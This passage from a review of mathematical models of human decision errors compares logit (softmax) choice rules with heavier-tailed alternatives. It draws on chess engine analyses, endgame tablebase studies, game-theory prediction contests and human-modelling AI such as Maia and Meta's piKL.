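| Fifth-best | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Tenth-best | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Average loss (pawns) | 0.270 | 0.145 | 0.270* | – |
| Average scaled loss | 0.111 | – | – | 0.111* |

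The players found the best move as often as the logit rule predicts but lost almost twice as much per move as it predicts, which suggests a heavy tail. The stretched exponential has a second parameter that makes large mistakes more common, and it fits the average loss. But its other predictions are worse than the logit rule's. For example, it predicts that players choose the second-best move 10.9% of the time, when they chose it 16.9% of the time.

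Logit predicts too many tenth-best moves and yet too small a loss, which is possible because a low-ranked move doesn't always lose much. In a quiet position the tenth-best move may lose a fifth of a pawn, while in a sharp one the second-best may lose a rook. The pattern in the table would arise if players often chose the second-best move even when it was terrible, and rarely chose the tenth-best even when it was nearly as good as the best. A rule that depends only on the size of the loss can't produce both habits, however heavy its tail.

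The average loss in pawns also exaggerates logit's failure, because players want to win games, not pawns. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) fitted a curve that converts a player's advantage in pawns into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. On this curve, going from level to one pawn down loses 18 percentage points of expected score, while going from four pawns ahead to three loses fewer than five.

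Measured by expected score, the players at London lost 2.89 points per move, and logit predicted 2.52. This shortfall of 13%, compared with 46% when loss is measured in pawns, is still far too large to be due to chance. But most of the loss that seemed to be missing from logit's prediction had little effect on the results of the games. The stretched exponential, which Regan had fitted to the loss in pawns, predicted 4.02 points, which is 39% too high. Regan reports that other fitting methods and formulas didn't fix these models, but gives detailed results only for losses in unadjusted pawns.

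### The double-logarithm rule

Regan's own rule makes the probability of each move a power of the probability of the best move:

pᵢ = p₁^exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here δᵢ is the payoff loss of move i, s and c are fitted numbers, and p₁ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower s makes players more sensitive to small differences, and a higher c makes large mistakes rarer. The name comes from taking logarithms twice, which gives

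ln ln(1/pᵢ) − ln ln(1/p₁) = (δᵢ/s)^c

The rule would become logit if c were 1 and the left side had a single logarithm. Regan fitted the rule using only the frequency of best moves and the average scaled loss. Its predictions were then within 0.6 percentage points of the observed frequency at every move rank from second to fifteenth.

Regan used scaled losses, which count errors for less when one side is well ahead, for the double-logarithm rule, but unscaled losses for the other two. Some of the improvement over logit may therefore be due to the scaling. Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (University at Buffalo, 2025), assume scaled losses throughout and still conclude that logit fails in chess, with or without the power c, but they don't include a table like the one for London.

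The double-logarithm rule, which fits the London games best, also predicts too many of the worst mistakes, so its tail is heavier than that of the players' actual errors. It predicts errors of four pawns or more on 0.67% of moves, but the players made them on 0.34%, or 35 times in all. For errors of at least two pawns, it predicts 1.38%, and the observed rate was 1.11%.

Whether that rule has a heavier tail than logit depends on the comparison. Suppose first that we compare the bad moves within one position, so that p₁ is fixed. Taking the logarithm of the rule gives

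ln pᵢ = ln p₁ × exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

The right-hand side is negative, and its size eventually grows faster than any multiple of δᵢ, so a bad enough move is less likely than under logit. Across positions that offer only two moves, p₁ rises towards 1 as the worse move gets worse, and a number close to 1 stays fairly large even when raised to a high power. The table shows both cases for s = 0.2 and c = 0.5, with logit curves that match at a loss of 0.2.

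| Loss of the worse move (pawns) | p₁ fixed at 50%: double logarithm | p₁ fixed at 50%: logit | Only two moves: double logarithm | Only two moves: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 15% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.60% | 0.43% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 1.8 | 0.00009% | 0.0011% | 11% | 0.19% |

For a mistake that loses 1.8 pawns, the rule predicts one-twelfth of logit's probability in the first case and more than fifty times logit's probability in the second. Under the rule, the odds between two moves depend on p₁, and therefore on which other moves are available, so it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its success at London suggests that players violate that condition too, but doesn't show that their errors are fat-tailed.

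The two-move case also helps explain why the rule overshoots. Regan observes that when one move is obvious and p₁ should be very close to 1, the exponents are too small to make the other moves as rare as they should be.

In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan mentions trying a power law, a conventional heavy-tailed rule in which the odds of a mistake are (1 + δ/s)^(−c). It seemed to work less well than the double-logarithm rule.

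This evidence has had little outside scrutiny. Regan uses the model to investigate cheating allegations for the World Chess Federation, and says that it fits well in every tournament tested. The 2014 workshop paper applies an earlier version of the model, which Regan and Haworth published, but doesn't compare it with logit. That comparison appears in a blog post and seminar notes, and nobody else seems to have repeated it.

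### What the players could see

The engine's values come from a deep search that the players couldn't do at the board. In *When is a Law “Natural”?* (2012), Regan showed how much this matters by collecting cases in which the engine Rybka 3 gave two moves exactly the same value and the player chose one of them. Any rule based on those values predicts an even split. But the players, who had never seen the engine's list, chose the move it listed first 38,048 times, or 58% of the time.

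The preference for the first-listed move was about the same among weak and strong players and at every stage of the game. Even when both moves were blunders, worse than the best move by a pawn or more, players chose the first-listed one in 827 of 1,392 cases (59%).

The likely reason is how the engine builds its list. It searches one move deeper in each round, and a move overtakes the one above it only if its new value is strictly higher. If two moves end up with equal values, the one listed first was usually ahead in an earlier, shallower round. Regan later confirmed this, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, another set of seminar notes. People also search less deeply than engines, so the move that scores higher in a shallow search probably looks better to them too.

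Regan therefore changed the model to predict moves from the values of shallower searches, and used the deepest values only to judge the moves' quality. This raised its predictive accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. In 10 to 20% of positions, the new model's most likely move is inferior according to the deep search. Neither logit nor a heavier-tailed rule could make that prediction from the deepest values, because both always give the highest probability to the best move.

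Players who follow logit exactly can therefore seem to make heavy-tailed errors, like the player in the first section who sometimes misreads the payoffs. In chess, the misreading often comes from a trap, a move that looks as good as the best move but loses several pawns to a reply the player overlooks.

Nobody has measured how much of the tail at London comes from traps. According to Regan's notes, engines refute most mistakes at a low search depth, so the missed replies usually weren't deeply hidden. But a player who overlooks a move's obvious refutation still misjudges its value, and this can't be distinguished from a large random error using the engine's values.

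Shallow values are also difficult to use well. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* describes an earlier and more ambitious model with a parameter for how strongly players respond to moves that look good at first. Regan fitted it to 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, a strong amateur level. Its fit to how often players chose moves of each rank was five to ten times closer than the old model's.

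Its predictions for individual positions were often badly wrong. In one opening position, players chose a rook move in 94 of 911 games, but the model gave it a probability of practically zero. In another position, two moves had equal final values, but one looked about a third of a pawn worse in some shallower searches. The model gave that move a probability of less than one in 5,000, and the player chose it.

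Regan compares the model to a box of stopped watches, each stuck at a different time. If those times are spread like the finishing times of a group of runners, timing each runner with a random watch will produce the right overall distribution, although no watch measures anything. The London table has the same weakness because it contains only totals and averages, so a rule could predict the right number of four-pawn blunders but put them all in the wrong positions.

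### Errors depend on the position

Players also make larger errors when one side is ahead. *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), a blog post on several thousand games by players rated near 2200, gives an average loss per move of 0.1 pawns in level positions, 0.2 for players 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 for players 1.1 pawns behind. The pattern was similar for amateurs and grandmasters. Regan and colleagues had already found the same pattern with four engines in 10,317 tournament games, and it was much weaker in games between computers.

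One explanation is that people judge differences relative to what is at stake, so half a pawn seems smaller to a player already three pawns ahead. Another is that players care about the result and relax when a pawn hardly affects it. Regan and colleagues tested the second explanation with games between players of unequal strength. A player whose opponent is rated 150 points higher needs an advantage of about a pawn to have even chances. If that explanation were right, the weaker player's errors should be smallest with that advantage. Instead, they were smallest when the position was level, whatever the opponent's rating.

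This favours the first explanation, though the blog post points out that engine values may also vary more in lopsided positions.

Combining data from even and lopsided positions can produce a heavy tail, just as combining data from careful and careless people does. Regan's scaling of losses is meant to remove this effect, but the logit test at London didn't use it.

Some positions are also much harder than others. In a demonstration recorded in the University at Buffalo notes, Regan estimated the playing strength of a group of players rated below 2000 from different subsets of their moves. On moves that took them at most eight seconds, they played at a level above 2800, like a world champion. On moves that took at least 300 seconds, they played below 1100, like a beginner. Differences in difficulty can explain this gap, because people think longest when they don't know what to do, and many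 quick moves are obvious recaptures. An analyst who fits one precision to all of these moves is averaging over this whole range.

### Endgames with known answers

For chess endgames with six pieces or fewer, computers have worked out whether every move wins, draws or loses under perfect play. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) used these results to study 227 million choices by about 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. In every position, the player had at least one winning move and at least one move that gave up the win. Players made a mistake 6% of the time, about a quarter as often as if they had chosen at random.

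Players made more mistakes in harder positions, even when the same result was at stake. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that players made mistakes about 3% of the time when they could force checkmate within 15 moves, and more than 20% of the time when the shortest forced checkmate took over 60. In both cases, a mistake turned a win into a draw or a loss. A choice rule based only on payoffs would have to predict the same error rate for any two positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, but difficulty still predicted mistakes when Salant and Spenkuch held those numbers constant.

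Players made larger mistakes less often, but the drop was smaller than logit implies. Based on the published counts, they chose 6.2% of the available winning moves, 1.36% of the drawing moves and 0.46% of the losing moves. If a draw is worth half a win, a losing move gives up twice as much as a drawing move. Under logit, the odds of choosing a losing move over a winning one should then be the square of the odds for a drawing move, or 0.048. The observed odds are 0.074, so losing moves were about one and a half times as common as logit implies.

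This calculation suggests a modest excess of large mistakes, but it is rough because losing moves and drawing moves may be available in different kinds of positions. Mixing easy and hard positions could produce an excess of that size by itself.

How much a mistake hurts a player's chances also depends on the opponent. Players who had just thrown away a forced win still won 31% of the time because their opponents also made mistakes, compared with 74% after a winning move. Some players may take such risks on purpose, since a move that only a very difficult reply can refute may be worth trying against a human, even though the tables and engines classify it as an error.

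Salant and Spenkuch mainly test whether players compare moves at all. In the models behind logit and its rivals, players estimate the value of each move with some error and choose the highest estimate. The alternative is satisficing, in which players look at moves one at a time and play the first that seems good enough. Suppose one of several winning moves becomes harder to evaluate, so that players more often estimate its value as much too high or much too low. Players who pick the highest estimate will sometimes choose this move because they overestimate it, so they should play the other winning moves less often. Satisficers will more often reject it and keep looking, so they should play the other winning moves more often.

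The others gained. Salant and Spenkuch measured difficulty by the number of moves to checkmate, and found the same result in small choice sets and in games with long time limits. They also tested 61,337 players individually and rejected maximisation for more than 80% of them. Their test allows errors with any tail, as long as the errors are symmetric, large ones are less likely than small ones, and harder moves have more spread-out errors.

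A preference for quick wins could also explain this result, because when one winning move takes longer to deliver checkmate, the others become more attractive even to someone who compares all of them. Salant and Spenkuch therefore also compared winning moves that take equally long but leave the opponent with different numbers of replies. More replies make a move harder to evaluate, but in practice lead to slightly quicker wins. When one winning move left more replies, players again chose the others more often.

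The test also assumes that a move's difficulty doesn't change how good it looks on average. If players undervalue complicated winning moves, for example because they distrust lines they can't work out, they could compare every move and still produce the same result. Salant and Spenkuch asked nearly 4,000 online players to classify endgame moves as winning, drawing or losing, and found more errors for harder moves. This supports the link between difficulty and noise, but we can't tell from the overall error rate whether players undervalue difficult wins. The evidence against a fixed logit rule is stronger than the evidence for satisficing, because difficulty plays no role in a fixed rule.

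### Learning the frequencies from games

Another approach is to learn how people play directly from their games instead of assuming a formula. The Maia models are neural networks that take a chess position and the players' ratings and give a probability for every legal move, without using engine values. Their output step may be a softmax, but they don't have to follow the logit rule, because the network can give each move any score that helps to predict human choices. A blunder can therefore get a high probability if people often make it.

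*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, a model trained on fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025. It correctly predicted the player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Unlike its predecessors, Maia-3 also uses the last few positions, which may reveal what a player is planning.

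This accuracy score is a poor measure of how well a model predicts large mistakes. It counts how often the move the model rates most likely is the one the player made, so a model could give every blunder a probability of zero and still score well. Monroe and colleagues also excluded all moves made after either player first had less than 30 seconds left, because those moves are noisier. People are most likely to blunder on these moves.

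Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves and trained two versions of a similar network. Only one version was given how much time each player had left and how fast they had been moving. On nearly 1.5 million positions from May 2026, that version predicted 56.2% of moves correctly and the other predicted 55.5%, so the timing information made little difference by this measure.

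The clock matters much more for the size of mistakes. Players with more than half of their time left lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move, and players with less than 5% left lost 1.36. When Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random from each network's probabilities, the network that received the clock time as input came within about 0.01 pawns of the human average in time trouble. The other network, which had learned one average of calm and hurried play, played too badly when players had plenty of time and too well when they were short of it, by about 0.15 pawns per move.

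When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the network with clock input blundered on 11.4%. Dziwniel and Lu then kept the positions the same but changed the clock input to show plenty of time. This network's blunder rate fell to 9.0%, close to the 9.5% of the network without clock input.

The clock therefore explains why a model that ignores it predicts too few blunders in time trouble, so the error distribution does not need a different tail. But the network blundered on 9.0% of these moves even when its input indicated no time pressure. If people respond to the clock as the network does, most of their blunders in time trouble come from difficult positions and would have happened even with more time.

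## Prediction contests on held-out human play

Researchers who study small matrix games have far less data than the builders of chess networks, so they usually compare formulas by how well each predicts games it wasn't fitted to. The best-known contests compare models of what players believe about each other and how many steps ahead they reason. Almost every model in them uses the logit rule, and the usual alternative is a constant rate of random errors. None of the contests described here included Cauchy errors or any other power law. They can still show how much the choice rule matters compared with beliefs and depth of reasoning, but the answer depends partly on how the researchers score the predictions.

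### How the score treats large mistakes

A researcher fits each model to some of the games and holds out the rest. The standard score is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people made in the held-out games. A model scores zero, the maximum, if it gave every one of those choices a probability of 1, and negative infinity if it gave any of them a probability of 0.

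Under logit with λ = 1, a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 10 has a probability of 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000, and the rule loses 10 log units each time someone makes it. The matching Cauchy rule gives the mistake a probability of 3.6%, or about 1 in 28, and loses only 3.3 units. But Cauchy also loses about 0.04 units each time someone chooses correctly, while logit loses almost nothing. The two rules score equally if people make the mistake once in 184 choices, and Cauchy scores better if they make it more often.

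In practice the analyst also fits λ, so a heavy tail can show up in a contest as poor predictions of ordinary choices. Suppose that people make a mistake 26.9% of the time when it loses 1 and 2.5% of the time when it loses 10, and that the training data contain 1,000 choices of each kind. The 25 large mistakes lower the fitted λ from 1 to 0.44. Logit then predicts 39% for small mistakes, which is far too high, and 1.3% for large ones, which is still too low. On new data of the same size, it scores about 39 log units worse than a rule with the right frequencies, and about 34 of those units come from the choices where a mistake loses 1.

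Some researchers instead score models by squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and observed frequency of each action. Fitting the same data this way leaves λ at almost exactly 1. Logit then predicts small mistakes accurately and practically no large ones, but underpredicting the frequency of large mistakes by 2.5 percentage points adds only 0.0006 to the squared error. Predicting 60% where the truth is 70% adds sixteen times as much. The tail therefore has little effect on the score, however many choices the contest includes.

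### Steps of reasoning

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models of how people play a game they haven't played before. The full version of their study, published in 2017, used 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier datasets. They fitted every model on nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different divisions of the data. Testing on held-out games matters even for models with few parameters, because a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on the test data only 45% of the time.

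Two of the models were quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and noisy introspection, in which people think about what others think, with more noise at every step. Two others, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, assume that people reason only a few steps. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and level-2 players to level-1 players. In a cognitive hierarchy, players at each level respond to a mix of players from all lower levels. In the versions that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, level-k players best respond except for errors at a constant rate, and cognitive hierarchy players above level 0 make no errors.

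The models with logit errors predicted better than the models with limited reasoning on five datasets and worse on five others, including the combined data. The fifth model, quantal level-k, predicted best overall. It combines limited reasoning with logit responses, and Stahl and Wilson had proposed it in 1994.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then varied the winning model one feature at a time, so the contribution of each feature can be compared. A score of 110 in the table means that the model gave the choices in a typical test set of about 1,400 a joint probability 10¹¹⁰ times higher than random guessing did, or about 20% higher per choice.

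| Change to the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy: replace perfect best responses with logit | about 90 | 110.5 |
| Level-k with logit: add level-2 players | 87.4 | 104.8 |
| Let level-2 players expect level-0 players too | 104.8 | 106.7 |
| Add level-3 players | 106.7 | 110.4 |
| Give each level its own precision | 110.4 | 111.3 |
| Keep one precision, but let players misjudge that of others | 110.4 | 113.1 |

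Making errors depend on payoffs improved predictions about as much as adding a second step of reasoning. Letting precision differ between levels improved them so little that the gain could be due to chance. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the cognitive hierarchy model with logit responses, which needs only two parameters, the precision λ and the average level.

The contest shows that errors depend on payoffs, but it doesn't test softmax's exponential form. Wright and Leyton-Brown write that payoff-sensitive errors may describe how people reason, or may just be a better approximation than uniform errors.

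The winning models also don't have logit tails. In the recommended version, λ is 0.20 per US cent and about 33% of players are at level 0, where they choose at random. Most of the games have three actions, and in those the model gives every action a probability of at least 11%, however much money it loses, so no single choice can reduce the model's log-likelihood by more than 2.2. A player following the logit rule at that λ would make a 50-cent mistake about once in 22,000 choices, but in the combined model nearly all such mistakes come from level 0.

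This floor would also make it difficult to tell how heavy-tailed the other players' errors are. If the players who do reason made a certain mistake 3.6% of the time, as under Cauchy errors, rather than almost never, the overall frequency of the mistake would rise from 10.9% to 13.3%. An analyst could easily account for that increase by slightly changing the model's share of level-0 players.

It isn't clear that a third of people really choose at random. Other studies have estimated the share at anywhere from 0 to 42%. In the level-k model with constant error rates, random errors by higher-level players look the same as choices by level-0 players, so the data are consistent with a level-0 share of anything between 1 and 42%. Random play may also stand in for something the models leave out. Wright and Leyton-Brown also fitted a version of Nash equilibrium with lapses, because in 82% of the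 games every Nash equilibrium ruled out some action that people had taken. Its estimated lapse rate was well over half, which reflects the poor fit of Nash equilibrium more than people's inattention.

### Letting precision differ between people

An analyst can also remove the thin tail by keeping logit for each person but letting λ vary between people. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, tried this on 1,210 choices from 17 games that students at two Californian universities played once each. They didn't hold any data back, so their results measure fit, not prediction.

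With one λ for all players and games, QRE fitted 137 log units better than random guessing. No model that predicts the same frequencies for everyone in a role could have gained more than 274. Letting λ vary across players, spread evenly over an interval, gained another 9 units. Because this added only one parameter, the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the first 137 units.

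The estimated interval for λ runs from 0 to 0.24, with payoffs in cents. This spread produces a power-law tail, as it does for the similar populations in the section on choice rules with heavier tails. The two fitted versions hardly differ for moderate mistakes. When there are two actions and one earns 10 cents less, the version with a single λ of 0.10 predicts that people choose the worse action 27% of the time, and the version with varied precision predicts 25%. When the difference is 50 cents, the predictions are 0.67% and 5.8%. So the data favoured the heavier tail, in one of the few such comparisons made with games.

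Even so, the gain may have little to do with differences between people. When Rogers and colleagues fitted each game separately, letting λ vary didn't significantly improve the fit in any of them. If the same people played all 17 games and differed a lot in precision, some sign of those differences should appear within individual games, although a game played once by at most 74 people provides little evidence. The pooled result could also arise if some games are harder than others.

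Changing what players believe helped more. Another version, in which players differ in precision and each believes that everyone else is less precise than they are, improved on ordinary QRE by 28 log units. But about 21% of players in that version have zero precision, meaning they play randomly, and the fit alone can't separate the effect of random play from that of mistaken beliefs.

Rogers and colleagues also ran a betting game in which logit QRE predicted too many obvious mistakes. Players who knew they would lose if the bet went ahead chose to bet 5.5% of the time, while QRE predicted 12.9%. Players who knew they would win refused the bet about 3% of the time, while QRE predicted 21%. Letting λ vary made no difference, because a mixture of λ values flattens the choice curve and fitting these choices required a steeper one. People seem to be much more precise when the right choice is easy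 to see than when they have to work out what others know.

### Rules of thumb in place of random play

Someone who seems to choose at random may be following a simple rule. Suppose that one action pays 90, 0 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another pays 50, 50 or 40. If the opponent's three actions are equally likely, the first action earns about 17 less on average than the second. A person who looks for the largest number in the table will still choose the first action every time, and an analyst who assumes logit errors or lapses will count each of those choices as a mistake.

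Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested whether modelling such rules is better than assuming random play for inferring what people want from what they do. In their main experiment, 185 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played 24 games with three actions and saw only the final payoffs. The researchers then wrote each payoff as a number of units of a good, times a value v per unit, plus a payment. They withheld v and checked how closely each model could recover it from people's choices.

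Their alternative to random play is a weighted average of four rules and a uniform choice. The rules favour actions with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the most equal outcome, or the largest total for both players. Each rule is itself a logit formula, with the feature that it looks at in place of expected payoff:

P(i) = Σ_r w_r exp(λ₀f_r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(λ₀f_r(j))

Here f_r(i) is the score of action i under rule r, and w_r is the weight of that rule. The uniform choice is a rule that scores every action equally. The table gives the average error in the estimate of v, as a percentage of its true value.

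| Model | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE with some random players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| QRE with some rule-of-thumb players | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with rule-of-thumb level 0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Replacing random players with rule-of-thumb players mattered more than the choice between equilibrium and a cognitive hierarchy. It also improved predictions for new games. When Chui and colleagues fitted the models to half the games with v = 5 and predicted average earnings in the other half, using rule-of-thumb players cut QRE's error from 24% to 12%.

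Adding random players to QRE probably made the estimates so much worse because logit's very low probabilities for large mistakes are useful in this task. When v is 5, an outcome can include up to 20 units of the good, so guessing that v is 10 changes some payoffs by 100 points. Many sensible choices then look like enormous mistakes, to which logit assigns almost no probability, and the guess is rejected. If the model includes random players, they can account for those choices, and a badly wrong guess may not be rejected. Heavy tails make a model less sensitive to a few strange choices, but also less sensitive to evidence that its payoffs are wrong.

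Chui and colleagues assumed the exponential form both for players who reason about others and for players who follow rules of thumb. They also tried a version in which rule followers never make errors, and it failed badly. But that version's likelihood jumps as v changes, and their fitting method often missed the best value, so the comparison isn't a clean test of logit either.

A neural network can learn the rules of thumb, so researchers don't have to list them. GameNet, which Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built in 2016, models level-0 players with a neural network and adds higher levels that respond to them with logit errors. It predicted far better than a cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 players. Strangely, it did best without the higher levels, which seemed to suggest that people don't reason about their opponents.

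d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, found a simpler explanation. They proved that GameNet's level-0 network can itself work out which action gives the opponent the highest possible payoff and compute a logit response to it. The higher levels were redundant because the network could already do their job.

Their own network, ElementaryNet, can't do this. Each part of it first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to one number. One part uses only their sum, so it treats an outcome that pays 9 to Ann and 1 to Bob the same as one that pays 1 to Ann and 9 to Bob, and the sum doesn't show which of the two Bob prefers. Other parts use only Ann's payoff, only Bob's, or only the difference. The network computes a distribution from each of these numbers and averages the distributions. D'Eon and colleagues proved that the result can never be a logit response to a sensible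 opponent.

ElementaryNet and GameNet were tested on data from 12 studies, with 50 random divisions into training, validation and test games. When combined with a cognitive hierarchy, the best ElementaryNet predicted about as well as the best GameNet. Without the hierarchy, it did no better than a hierarchy with random level-0 players, so people seem to reason about their opponents. But the fitted models put more than 75% of players at level 0, compared with 33% when level-0 players choose at random. Much of the behaviour that simpler models treat as imprecise reasoning may be people following rules that ignore what the opponent is likely to do.

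d'Eon and colleagues show that if ElementaryNet responds to the opponent's payoffs at all, then in some games it chooses an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, with at least some fixed probability, however large the loss. A person who always picks the fairest outcome behaves this way too. An analyst who looks only at that person's own payoffs would read the resulting tail as a lapse rate. Unlike lapses, though, these choices occur only in some games, and one can predict which.

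The result is about what the network can do, and d'Eon and colleagues didn't measure how often people choose such actions when the losses are large. They also assumed logit for the higher levels and scored the models by squared error, so the contest couldn't have shown much about rare mistakes.

### Noise that varies with the game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Computers generated the games, so the collection isn't skewed toward games that researchers chose because a particular theory predicts them badly. About 4,700 people each played 20 games without learning the results. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents, and each person was paid for one game chosen at random.

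Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's choices directly from the payoffs. They then scored every other model by its completeness, meaning the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieved. All the scores come from held-out games.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1, logit, risk aversion, fixed λ | 82% |
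| Level-2, as above, but players may misjudge others' precision | 86% |
| Level-1, logit, risk aversion, λ varies with the game | 91% |
| Level-2, own and believed precision vary with the game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, everything varies with the game | 97% |

In the models with varying λ, a second neural network sets the precision for each game from its payoffs. This improved the level-1 model by nine percentage points, more than any change in beliefs among the models with a fixed λ. According to the 2024 preprint of the study by Zhu and colleagues, QRE with risk aversion and a fixed λ reached 78%, slightly below the level-1 model. Letting people's own precision vary also helped more than letting their beliefs about others' precision vary.

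The advantage held in a second experiment, in which about 1,000 new people played 500 new games. Letting λ vary reduced the level-1 model's squared error in those games by 37%, although the researchers had trained the model only on the original data.

People were less precise in games that looked harder. Zhu and colleagues built an index of difficulty from features such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires, how much its payoffs vary and how hard it is to compare the two actions. In games that scored high on the index, people took longer and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were modest (between 0.2 and 0.25). The index accounts for only about a third of the variation in the precision that the network learned.

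The model's success is not evidence for logit over Cauchy errors. Each player has only two actions, so once the network can choose λ for each game, logit can match any frequency above one half. Cauchy errors with a variable width would do just as well, so the exponential is only a convenient way to turn the network's output into a probability. The model's success does show that people usually favour the action that a cautious level-1 player would favour, and that a network can learn from the payoffs how strongly they favour it.

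Some of the variation in λ could come from the network correcting for a tail that is too thin. Suppose everyone follows logit with λ = 1 and a 5% lapse rate, as described earlier. To match their choices, plain logit must use a λ of about 1 in games where the worse action loses 1, and about 0.37 in games where it loses 10. A network that learned to lower λ when the payoff gap is large would reproduce the lapses perfectly, and an analyst might mistakenly conclude that games with large payoff gaps are difficult.

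This can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues plotted people's choices against the gap in expected utility between the two actions, separately for easy and difficult games. At the same gap, people chose the better action less reliably in the difficult games. A single choice rule based on payoff differences can't produce two curves, however heavy its tail. The gaps may be wrong, though, because Zhu and colleagues calculated them as if everyone expected their opponent to play randomly. If people in some games expect their opponent to play differently, their choices will look noisier than they are.

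The data are large enough for a better test of the tail, but nobody seems to have designed the analysis for it. With about 39 choices per game, a particular large mistake that people make 2.5% of the time would appear about once per game on average, and squared error barely changes between one such mistake and none. An analyst would have to combine games with similar losses and difficulty, give logit and a heavier-tailed rule the same flexibility across games, and score them by log-likelihood.

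### Diplomacy and other large games

Plain logit has a different problem when there are very many actions. A player in the board game Diplomacy gives orders to all their units at once and may have millions of possible combinations. With λ = 1, an action worth 10 less than the best one gets only 1/22,000 of its weight. But a million such actions together outweigh the best one by 45 to 1, so a logit player would nearly always do something absurd, and a player with a heavier-tailed rule would do so even more often. Raising λ enough to prevent this would make the logit player distinguish far too sharply between sensible moves.

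In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob, David Wu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, dealt with this by starting from what people do. Their method, piKL, first trains a network to imitate human games. Write τ(a) for the probability that this network gives to action a. The method then looks for the policy that maximises expected payoff minus a penalty for straying from τ, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution has the same form as the rule for rational inattention:

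P(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(λu(a))

Here λ is the precision, whereas Jacob and colleagues use λ for its inverse, the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the method copies the imitation network, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. Because people almost never give absurd orders, those orders start with almost no weight, however many there are. Each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so the method computes all players' policies together by repeated adjustment.

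Under this rule, the odds of a mistake against the best action are the imitation network's odds times exp(−λΔ), where Δ is the payoff loss. If people often fall into a certain trap, the network can learn this from the data, and the exponential only reduces the odds it assigns. The rule can therefore predict that a costly blunder is common if λ is small, because the tail of its predictions then comes mainly from human games. The tail comes mainly from the exponential only when λ is large.

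In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues built the same penalty into a search through possible moves. The search predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone and also played better. In Diplomacy without communication between players, piKL matched the accuracy of imitation and played much better. So adding payoffs to a model of human play can improve its predictions, or at least need not make them worse. These comparisons don't test the exponential, because Jacob and colleagues didn't try another way of combining payoffs with human frequencies.

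A single λ forces a compromise. A low value predicts people well but plays too much like them, and a high value plays well but expects too much of everyone else. Later in 2022, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution, in a method called DiL-piKL. If f is the density of that distribution, the predicted frequency of action a is

P(a) = ∫ f(λ) τ(a) exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(λu(b)) dλ

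Other players then have to allow for both careful and careless opponents, while the program can choose its own moves with a high λ. For a given τ, this is a mixture of weighted logit rules, so the odds of a mistake flatten as the loss grows. This tail was a by-product of designing a strong player that could cope with humans.

Bakhtin and colleagues used the method to train a program called Diplodocus. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it achieved higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. This is good evidence that the program's model of its opponents was useful, but weak evidence about any particular choice rule, because a program can win with a model that mispredicts rare blunders as long as its plans don't depend on them.

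Meta then used piKL in Cicero, a program that also negotiates with other players in ordinary language. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. More recent work on predicting chess moves, such as Maia-3, has mostly used larger collections of games to learn how often people play each move, without using payoffs.

Researchers who study security games, in which a defender guards targets against a human attacker, have kept the softmax formula but changed its inputs. In 2013 Thanh Nguyen and colleagues proposed replacing the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of being caught, the reward for success and the penalty for failure, so that the probability of attacking a target is proportional to the exponential of that sum. In experiments with 547 people, a defender who planned with this model did better than one who used a cautious method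 without a detailed model of the attacker. The weights can capture an attacker who cares too much about the reward, so a choice that looks like a large mistake under expected payoff may be a small one under the weighted sum. But the experiments compared planning methods and did not establish whether the probability of the attackers' remaining mistakes fell exponentially with their size.
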